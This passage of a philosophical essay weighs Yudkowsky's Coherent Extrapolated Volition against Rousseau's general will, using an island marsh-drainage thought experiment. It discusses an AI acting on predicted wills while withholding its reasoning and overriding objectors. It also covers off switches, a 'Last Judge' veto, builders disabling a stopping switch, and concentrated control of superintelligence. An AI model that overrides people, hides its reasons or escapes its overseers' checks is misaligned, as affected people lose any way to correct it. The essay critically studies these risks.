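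Yudkowsky could answer that the AI will model this too, since it is supposed to extrapolate people growing up together and influencing one another. It might predict exactly what the islanders would conclude after ten evenings of argument. But the islanders would not have had the argument, so they would not have learned from it, just as students would not learn from a course that their university cancelled because it could predict their final essays.

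Kim (2024), in *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau*, is more willing to let a machine take over. Kim argues that people cannot in practice form a general will, because majority voting neglects minorities and parties settle for victory or a shallow compromise. Kim thinks an AI using large amounts of data could be impartial and might find policies that everyone could accept. One example is ROBAMA, a system that Kim says can survey more than 5,000 public opinions a day.

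The complaint about majorities is fair, but the remedy conflicts with two of Kim's other claims. The first is that the general will is a moral idea which nobody can confirm as an empirical fact. If so, more data would not show that the AI had found it. The second is that citizens are free only when they take part in forming the general will, which they would not be doing if an AI formed it for them. Kim sees some of the danger, warning that government by algorithm may threaten the basic principle of democracy, and asks for AI that can explain its decisions in terms people understand.

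### An AI that keeps its reasons to itself

Yudkowsky wants nearly the opposite. He thinks an AI that argued with people, or even showed its reasoning, would hurt them, because people should invent their own philosophies. He argues that the AI finds out what people would conclude by modelling how they think, so if they got into the habit of settling every hard question by asking the AI, an accurate model of them would show only that they ask the AI. He imagines someone who asks his own extrapolated will a moral question and learns that his only way of answering it is to ask his extrapolated will.

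This danger is real, and it extends beyond the AI's calculations. Rousseau worried about something similar in II.3, where he wants each citizen to think only his own thoughts. When people vote as members of factions, he says, there are only as many votes as factions. An AI that could out-argue anybody might leave a hundred islanders all holding the AI's opinion. The AI would protect their independence by keeping quiet.

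But the AI's silence creates a problem that Yudkowsky does not discuss. On Cohen's account, people who obey a law obey themselves only if they share the reasons for it. The AI may have reasons that all the islanders would accept, but they cannot accept or answer reasons they have never heard. If the AI is wrong about the depth of the wells, the man who dug them could correct it, provided he knows that its plan depends on them.

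The eighteen islanders who fear for their water would be worst affected. If the AI keeps its reasoning to itself, it must either give up the drainage or force it on people whom an hour with a map would have persuaded. Yudkowsky's argument does not require the AI to withhold such facts, since people can learn where the groundwater is and still develop their own philosophy. The argument applies much better to the twelve who love the marsh. They disagree with the AI about how much a familiar view is worth compared with other people's children, and people ought to work out that kind of question for themselves. A sensible version of the rule would let the AI give facts freely but withhold its verdicts on what matters in life.

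Even that is not quite enough when the AI is about to act. A friend may decline to say what he thinks of someone's marriage, but he can hardly decline while changing the locks on the house. If the AI will drain the marsh partly because it has decided that the view matters less than the twelve believe, it has already judged the matter, and the only remaining question is whether they may know its judgment. Under the few simple background rules Yudkowsky would like to see in a good world, the islanders would know what the AI was going to do, but not why.

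Rousseau doesn't fully support Cohen here. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* points to a note in his *Letters Written from the Mountain* where, much in Cohen's spirit, he takes giving an opinion in an assembly to mean stating one's advice and the reasons for it. But the legislator of II.7 cannot make ordinary people understand his reasons, so Rousseau has him attribute his laws to the gods, "persuading without convincing". Yudkowsky is more honest, as he doesn't want anyone to regard the AI as a god and would like it to "shut up and help". The legislator still has to win a vote, though, and if his appeal to the gods doesn't move the people, there is no law. The AI's silence is supposed to keep people's judgement independent until they are ready to vote directly, but they have no vote in the meantime.

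### How well language models predict what people think

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI's forecasts are perfect. Researchers have begun to measure how well existing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make such forecasts.

The best-known early attempt is Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They recruited over a thousand Americans through an online panel, and an AI interviewer talked with each of them for two hours. Participants also completed surveys and behavioural experiments, then repeated them two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model access to what one participant had said and prompted it to answer as that person would.

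The repeat two weeks later matters because people do not always give the same answers twice. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that the simulations of 1,052 people reproduced their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers. If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers after two weeks, a simulation at that level would match 68 of the 100, not 85.

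A later study, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), is less encouraging about individuals. It tested "digital twins", models that imitate particular people on the basis of data about them, on questions unlike those in the data. Their average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Twins given only a person's demographic details scored 0.746, so the rest of the personal data made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. It did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, but the correlation remained modest. The study suggests that twins may mostly rely on stereotypes about people of a given kind.

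The two studies used different questions and different measures, so they do not contradict each other. The second is more worrying for an AI that acts on people's wills, because the AI would constantly have to predict what people think about things they have never discussed. A twin of the schoolteacher might correctly predict that she favours drainage, as most women of her age and education on the island do, but it would be much less likely to predict that she objects to twins.

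Populations seem easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) used no interviews and no individual training records. In 400 comparisons between groups, taken from kinds of opinion survey included in its model's training, the model predicted the direction of the difference correctly 84.3 per cent of the time. Its predicted spread of answers on those surveys was off by about 0.06, meaning roughly six in every hundred simulated respondents would have had to answer differently for the totals to match. On new questions the error was about 0.05, though two comparison systems did better.

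Another option is to ask people some questions and predict the remaining answers. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) trained six language models on Brazilians' preferences among policy proposals. Each voter might one day have a personal "twin", a model of their preferences that helps them take part in many more decisions. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of real answers could give a more accurate estimate of the whole population's preferences than the sample alone. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) continues this work with Brazilian data, testing whether twins can predict a citizen's view of proposals that the citizen has not yet evaluated. It also studies how attackers might exploit the twins.

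These results fit Yudkowsky's guess that a population's will might be much easier to predict than any one person's. He thought that very rough models of individuals, built from very little information, might be enough to get some things right. He adds that he would enjoy the sense of participation that came from knowing his own details and choices had played a part, but he supposes that CEV could work without this. By Rousseau's standard it could not, because a total reached without regard to who said what does not count anyone's vote, even if it is correct.

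Getting the total right may also be hard when the aim is to find agreement. The twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* varied less than the people they imitated. *Conditional Endorsement*, which simulates how Canadian adults would judge their country's AI strategy, lists earlier findings that synthetic answers are less varied than human ones and that models understate the differences within the groups they portray. In CEV this would bias the AI towards acting, because the AI acts where wills agree, and a model that makes people too much alike will find agreement that isn't there. It would first miss people with unusual reasons, such as the ten islanders with family graves beside the marsh.

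A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes than a language model of 2025. The more serious problem is that these studies don't test what CEV needs. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares four models, each given seven different sets of information about a person, by how well they reproduce that person's answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire. It treats the human answers as the "gold standard". Every study of this kind needs some such standard, and people's present answers are the natural choice. But CEV is meant to depart from those answers whenever people would change them on reflection. A model that predicted today's views perfectly would predict that forty islanders oppose drainage, and the AI would still have to decide how many of them to overrule.

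Often nobody can confirm an extrapolated answer. Researchers could test the AI's claim about the eighteen by showing them the map and asking again, and a long run of successes would be good evidence that it understands how people respond to facts. But the AI predicts that the twelve would change their minds after fifty years, and it plans to drain the marsh this spring. They will then spend those fifty years beside a dry field, so their later views will not show what they would have thought if the marsh had still been there. Success with the eighteen would be some reason to trust the AI about the twelve, but not a strong one, because learning a fact is a much simpler change than becoming a different sort of person.

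### Taking people at their word

AI companies already have to decide how far their systems should follow what people say. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets this out in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which explains the changes, says that models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

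This gives people's actual words much more weight than CEV does. If Fred asks for box A, a model following the Spec would start from his request, and a theory about what a wiser Fred would want would have to outweigh it. But the reasoning differs less from Yudkowsky's than the result does. A "signal" is evidence of something else, and "ordinarily" allows for cases where other evidence is better. If a future model could read people's values more clearly from their behaviour than from their instructions, this reasoning alone would not justify preferring the instructions. The justification would have to be that Fred is entitled to decide about his own box.

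The comparison with Rousseau has limits too, because an instruction to a chatbot is not a vote. Fred can tell the model what to do for him, but he has no say in the boundaries it works within. That is closer to Tallent's concern in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI* (2025). Tallent argues that automated systems controlled by a few large companies erode the general will by putting public debate into private hands, making people's habits more individual, weakening personal and collective will, and creating a risk of technological despotism.

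Tallent proposes educating citizens about AI, so that they can form a general will on the subject, and giving them public platforms on which to express it. He wants people to renew the social contract by taking part in choices about AI itself. Public participation would be slower than a forecast and might well produce worse decisions about marshes, but it would let the schoolteacher say no to the twin before anyone had built it.

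## Whether the AI would be a new master, and what could protect people who object

The schoolteacher can refuse a twin today because its makers are people whom a law or a public outcry could stop. She could not stop a superintelligence, but by Neuhouser's test that alone would not make her unfree. He asks whether compulsion keeps people out of one another's power, and she cannot stop the constables either. An AI might protect her from landlords and rich neighbours far better than constables do. It might also put her in the position of the weaver before the tenancy law, who kept his cottage only because his landlord happened to be good-natured.

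### Rules that work like laws of nature

The best case for the AI rests on the few background rules that Yudkowsky would like a good world to have. People could use these rules much as a miller uses a river. Yudkowsky thinks such a world would be easier to understand than any modern legal system.

Suppose one of the rules is that anyone who needs a house gets one. Under the tenancy law, the weaver still needed the cottage and had to rely on a court. Under the new rule, he can move out on the day the landlord mentions the hay. The landlord keeps his cottages but loses the power that came with them. Rousseau hoped in *Emile* that laws as inflexible as nature's would turn dependence on men back into dependence on things, but human laws need human enforcers. An AI could enforce its rules without constables, and nobody could win an exemption by flattering it.

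An AI that worked in this way would also have fewer people to overrule. To end malaria on the island, it might change the parasite so that mosquitoes could no longer carry it. It could then leave the marsh alone, so the twelve would keep their view and the ten their family graves. Someone who objected to altering nature would have no machine to block, but at least the AI would not have to physically move him.

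But Emile's tutor arranges much of what the boy takes for necessity. The AI's rules might feel as natural to the islanders as a river, but they would always express somebody's will, because Yudkowsky wants the AI to replace them when people's extrapolated wills call for it. If the islanders knew this, they would be better off than Emile, but others could still change the rules they lived under. The islanders also could not count on getting the rules at all. Yudkowsky leaves them out of the initial dynamic, partly because such features are harder to remove later than to add.

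### Who would hold the power

If the AI had no aims of its own, an islander would be subject to everyone else, whose wills it carried out. Yudkowsky writes that if the extrapolated wills of 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish, they might rewrite the procedure to leave out the other 20 per cent. Or they might let anyone with computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, since the 80 per cent would lose nothing by it. He calls this "a real possibility" and refuses to rule it out in advance. The 20 per cent would be in much the same position as the forty households who rented from the sixty, except that a tenant might move to another republic.

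The builders would have a different kind of power, because they would choose the initial dynamic. Yudkowsky calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but he admits that their choice may greatly affect where humanity ends up. He adds that a bird chirping in the programmers' window might also have a huge effect. Several reasonable starting definitions of a person's will might all lead to the same place. If each instead led to a different final definition that looked best by its own standard, he would accept any that made a good place to live.

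The bird is a poor comparison because it has no idea what its chirping will lead to, while the programmers can foresee some results of their choices. Whether sixty votes are enough to drain the marsh depends on the voting rule. If the islanders disagree about which rule to use, somebody has to give the AI another rule for settling that before it can find out what "the islanders" want. Cederborg and Chi (2024), in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, make this point about any AI that tries to help "us" achieve what "we" want. Builders can also decide a great deal by mistake. For years, nobody noticed that a fairly prominent version of CEV had the flaw that let people who wanted to hurt others demand almost anything.

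After the launch, though, Yudkowsky's programmers would have no special role. Their mistakes would bind them along with everyone else, and nobody would have reason to flatter them. This matters for Neuhouser's test because a lawgiver who has given up his power cannot use it to get favours, such as having the weaver bring in his hay.

The islanders would therefore have to trust the builders to give up control. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, warns that whoever controls AI systems that outperform people in most fields essentially controls the world's productive capacity. Rousseau thought masters depend on the people who serve them, and the miller has to sell his flour eventually. But someone who kept control of such an AI might not need anyone's work, purchases or votes, which would leave other people with nothing to bargain with.

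Arbital's plan to build a limited AI first and attempt CEV second could put somebody in this position for a time. Cederborg and Chi imagine that a coalition of rival governments controls the first AI and can use it to stop every competitor. In principle, the coalition could then take as long as it liked to decide what the second AI should do. But if a member faced an election or the coalition was about to collapse, the governments might launch whatever looked best at the time. An electorate could make the same mistake if a shrinking majority wanted to settle matters before it lost power.

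So the AI could pass Neuhouser's test and fail Pettit's. If the builders gave up control of it, it might free the islanders from one another more completely than any republic has. But they would all still depend on one power that none of them could resist or escape, and they would need a way to stop it.

### The Last Judge and the off switch

Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome before the launch. The judge could only approve the launch or stop it. He is not sure that a judge will be necessary, and he doubts whether the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans of 1800 could have seen the year 2000, he thinks, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether slavery should end if that would be the result. He is certain that something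 about even a very good future would horrify people alive now.

Not looking at the outcome beforehand is dangerous too. In a thought experiment in Arbital's article, ancient Greeks build a CEV and refuse on principle to look, and a fault in their design turns the world into paperclips. If they do look, they may be tempted to change the result because it contains too few glorious deaths in battle. The article suggests that one volunteer might look at the outcome alone, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer vetoes it, so that the programmers learn only that they must stop.

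The judge is a living person, which brings this closer to a real veto than most of the other safeguards. But he is not one of the ten. He sees their graves, but he also sees a world that may have got rid of malaria and old age, and he cannot spare the marsh while approving the rest. To protect the ten, he would have to deny everyone everything else the AI offered, which he would be unlikely to do. Once he has answered 1, his job is over, and someone who first objects a year later has nobody to appeal to.

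The programmers may also switch the AI off at any point before the final launch, by a team vote if they wish, but they may not adjust a running CEV to suit themselves. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He reasons that steering would amount to taking over the world, while switching the AI off leaves humanity no worse off than before.

This distinction is less clear if the team can switch off one version and try another. Yudkowsky would allow at least three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). One bit is equivalent to a choice between two options, so a team that chose freely among sixteen versions would have four bits. Yudkowsky says that searching for a version that suited the team especially well would be gerrymandering, so he recognizes that using an off switch repeatedly can be a way to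 steer the outcome.

The islanders cannot reach this switch. They could write to the programmers, who might be conscientious and listen, but they would be relying on the programmers' goodwill, just as the weaver relies on his landlord's when he appeals to him. The programmers may even come to distrust the switch themselves. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg (2023) imagines sensible people whose switch keeps stopping the launch. They decide that it is probably faulty, and they disable it because they fear that a rival will launch something worse. In his example an extrapolated person controls the switch, but a frightened team would presumably feel the same pressure if a living judge kept saying no.

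### Safeguards that consult only predictions

Two other safeguards work without consulting anyone alive. One shuts the AI down if people's extrapolated wills reject the whole scheme. This doesn't protect the eighteen or the twelve, since the AI predicts that they would come to agree, and it would protect the ten only if the extrapolated wills of most of humanity also rejected the scheme.

The other comes from Arbital's article, which considers what the people behind the project should do if 90 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish. The 90 per cent might, for example, allow people to own artificial conscious beings as slaves so long as they themselves were among the owners. The article proposes the following procedure:

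1. The AI works out everyone's CEV, ignoring any worry people would have about the check that comes next. Otherwise they might shape their wishes to pass it.
2. The AI extrapolates the wills of those who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. These extrapolated contributors may approve or reject everyone's CEV but not amend it. They consider only whether it is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something better.
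3. If they approve, the AI carries it out. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' wills and welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The extrapolated contributors vote on this second result. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

The article defends this by saying that fairness does not oblige the contributors to run an AI they would regret having built. That is a good reason to let builders refuse, and their refusal may also save the artificial slaves, who have no vote. But it does little for the ten islanders, whose neighbours are decent people with a reasonable plan. The ten have no vote unless they contributed. Even a living programmer who was appalled by the result could not vote against it here, because the AI would consult only a prediction of what he would think after extrapolation.

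A comment under the Arbital article complains that CEV gives people like the contributors too little influence. The commenter argues that if the aim is to stop people fighting over the AI, each person should have enough influence to have no reason to defect, and that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. This may be a good way to avoid a fight, but it would give people influence in proportion to the trouble they could cause, so a schoolteacher on a small island would get very little.

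### Rovner's objection and Yudkowsky's two replies

Rovner, the reader who objected to coercion, was also uncomfortable with Yudkowsky's admission that 80 per cent of humanity might disenfranchise the rest. Yudkowsky suggested that Rovner believed in inalienable rights that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. But an AI can learn about such rights only from people who believe in them, and most of extrapolated humanity might not. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him if he did not share it. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answered. Yudkowsky said that this would already mean building the AI around individuals instead of humanity. When Rovner said that libertarians do not impose their wills on others, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

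Rovner ended by saying that he thought he understood but still felt uncomfortable. He probably gave in too easily. A rule that the AI must not act on adults who refuse would give those adults no power to run anyone else's life. In the marsh case, the sixty supporters could still call an assembly or dig with spades, as they could before the AI existed. They would lose only its help in overriding their neighbours, and it is hard to see how withholding that help amounts to taking over the world. Yudkowsky similarly defends the programmers' off switch by saying that a refusal leaves people in the same position as before.

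His reply is stronger against a right that the AI would enforce on other people. If the AI took the sixty islanders' spades because ten people objected, the programmers would have settled a dispute between islanders by including that right. Even under the narrower right, a child whom the AI could have saved may die of malaria. A right to refuse therefore can't cover everything that affects the person who refuses.

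Yudkowsky also says that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. This is a good reason to write down very few and let people amend them, but a weak reason to write down none, because leaving rights out may also be a mistake. He admits that a decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

His other reply is that a collective procedure can later become an individual one, but not the reverse. This is true if the AI permanently divides authority among separate individuals, since they would have no common procedure left for changing how they interact. But the builders could make a right to refuse temporary, so that it lapsed after thirty years unless the people alive then voted to keep it. That would also help with the worry that the builders would be permanently deciding who counts as an adult.

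A collective procedure also can't always be replaced by an individual one. If 80 per cent had excluded the other 20 per cent, the excluded people would have no say in whether they could come back. Some acts are irreversible under any procedure, so once the machines had dug through the graves, granting individual rights would be too late to help the ten.

Yudkowsky has another reason for not ruling out coercion. He thinks that people's ability to affect one another without consent is a deep part of human life, and that it may be good for them to have to pay some attention to humanity as a whole instead of hiding in a cave. He has a point, since a village where nobody could knock on a door without prior agreement would be lonely. But this doesn't justify letting in a superintelligence, because a neighbour who knocks is roughly the householder's equal and will leave if told to.

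### Wishes about other people

Cederborg's answer starts from the fanatics who would create hell for everyone else. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) argues that the lottery was only part of the problem. The fanatics' wish is about other people, each of whom has almost no influence over whether the AI adopts it, because billions of others outweigh any one person. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) extends the criticism to any AI that does what a group wants.

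Cederborg suggests that the AI protect each person by ignoring any wish about her unless it counts as concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI taking it into account. This rule would stop the fanatics, since nobody could describe their wish as concern for the victims, and the victims would hardly approve. He offers it as an outline that many designs could fit, and the details matter a great deal.

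The rule would not protect the ten islanders, because their neighbours' wish is about mosquitoes and children's health, and the ten are merely in the way. People often harm others without having any wishes about them, as when the owner of a new mill takes a village's water.

Cederborg's exception for concern would also let the AI act on some wishes that the affected person has explicitly refused. If Fred's sister wants to sell his house for his own good, her wish counts as concern for his well-being, so the AI could act on it without his approval. Cederborg could prevent this paternalism by removing the exception. Removing it would do little harm, because an unconscious man, for example, would presumably approve of his wife's wish that a doctor treat him.

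But what a person "would approve" is a prediction too. When she is awake and able to answer, the AI could ask her, and the rule could require her actual approval. The schoolteacher could then veto her neighbours' wish to include a model of her mind.

Such a veto can go too far. Suppose a woman wants her violent husband kept away from her. The veto would let him block her wish, because it is about him and does not come from concern for him. The AI could still protect her by treating it as a wish about her own safety. But the fanatics could recast their wish in the same way, saying that they wish only to live in a world free of heretics. To tell the two cases apart, the builders would need some idea of what each person is entitled to decide.

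### Protected spheres, exit and a guardian

One way to settle this is to give everyone a protected sphere, a set of things the AI may not act on without that person's consent, whatever other people want. The schoolteacher's mind is an easy case because her neighbours lose very little if the AI is not allowed to model it. The AI can still estimate the views of the other ninety-nine. The marsh is much harder because all the islanders live beside it, and if each had a veto, one of them could keep the rest exposed to malaria. For things that people share, some kind of vote seems unavoidable.

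Leaving might help those who lose the vote. An AI with enough resources could offer the ten another island, and Yudkowsky mentions people who might want private universes even for infants. That would suit someone who mainly wants to be left alone, but the ten want to stay near their dead. They would also need protection from anyone who followed them, and if the AI provided it, they would still be under its power even though they no longer lived by its rules. Their children would grow up somewhere they had not chosen, with only their parents to turn to.

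Another possible protection is to have several powerful AIs. In a discussion of *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, a participant expects several but still worries about concentrated power. A commenter suggests international laws to protect a plurality of values, and possibly a "Guardian AI". If several AIs of similar strength could block one another, an islander might appeal from one to another, which is close to the divided power that Pettit prefers. But a single guardian strong enough to restrain all the others would bring back Pettit's dilemma.

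Vetoes can also undo the protection that Neuhouser values. If the weaver may refuse the AI's protection, his landlord can require him to refuse it as a condition of the lease. Under the tenancy law, the weaver could not sign away his protection, but an AI that respected every refusal would let him do so. The background rule about houses would help, because a weaver who could always get another house would have little reason to sign. If he signed anyway, the choice would more likely be his own. A veto is therefore safer for people whose basic needs are secure, and safer still if they can withdraw a refusal at any time.

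### Whether respect for objections should itself need approval

Yudkowsky would leave all these protections to people's extrapolated wills. The AI would provide vetoes or protected spheres if extrapolation showed that people would want them, and he guesses that whatever replaced the initial dynamic would have a Bill of Rights built in. That Bill of Rights might even bind later generations who had changed their minds. He objects to writing permanent rights himself, but not to having them. He may be right that people would choose such protections, since most people dislike being forced and learning more seems unlikely to change that.

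But this arrangement is likely to fail when people most need it. An AI that extrapolates people's wills well will probably give objectors a veto or seldom wrong them. If it extrapolates badly, the same error may lead it to conclude that people do not want a veto. The veto should therefore not depend on the extrapolation it is meant to guard against.

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* gives a reason to doubt that an objector could reject a bad method, even though Yudkowsky asks the AI to extrapolate people as they would wish. Suppose the builders require every extrapolated person to approve of the procedure that produced him. One possible result is Dave, who approves of a procedure if and only if it produces Dave. The requirement strongly favours people like him. Now suppose every reasonable extrapolation of the schoolteacher would reject a procedure that favours Daves. The requirement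 rules out all of those versions of her, so Dave may end up representing her precisely because she would not have wanted him to. Dave is content, the schoolteacher does not understand what has happened, and the AI has no reason to object because it takes its aim from the procedure.

Nobody knows how likely this is, and a careful builder might find a way to exclude Dave. But the example shows how requiring approval can remove the critics it was meant to satisfy. Critics who can object from outside the procedure are harder to remove.

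Cederborg does not think builders can rely on living people's approval instead, because probably nobody understands extrapolation well enough to make an informed choice. That is a good reason to give their approval little weight, but a weaker reason to ignore their refusal. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's explanation cannot give informed consent, and the surgeon can't treat his confusion as permission to operate.

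If the builders gave people a right to refuse that did not need the extrapolation's approval, they would still be acting on their own moral opinion, and Yudkowsky could compare them to the Americans of 1800. But the Americans who would have vetoed interracial marriage objected to what other people did with one another. A right to refuse only what the AI does to oneself would not have let them block those marriages, so it is less likely than a Last Judge to preserve the prejudices of its time. The builders should admit that they would still be imposing this right on any future majority that wanted to overrule people for their own good.

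Such a right would protect the schoolteacher's mind and Fred's choice of box, but it would not save the marsh. To save it, the ten would need a vote among living islanders and the chance to persuade their neighbours to use nets.
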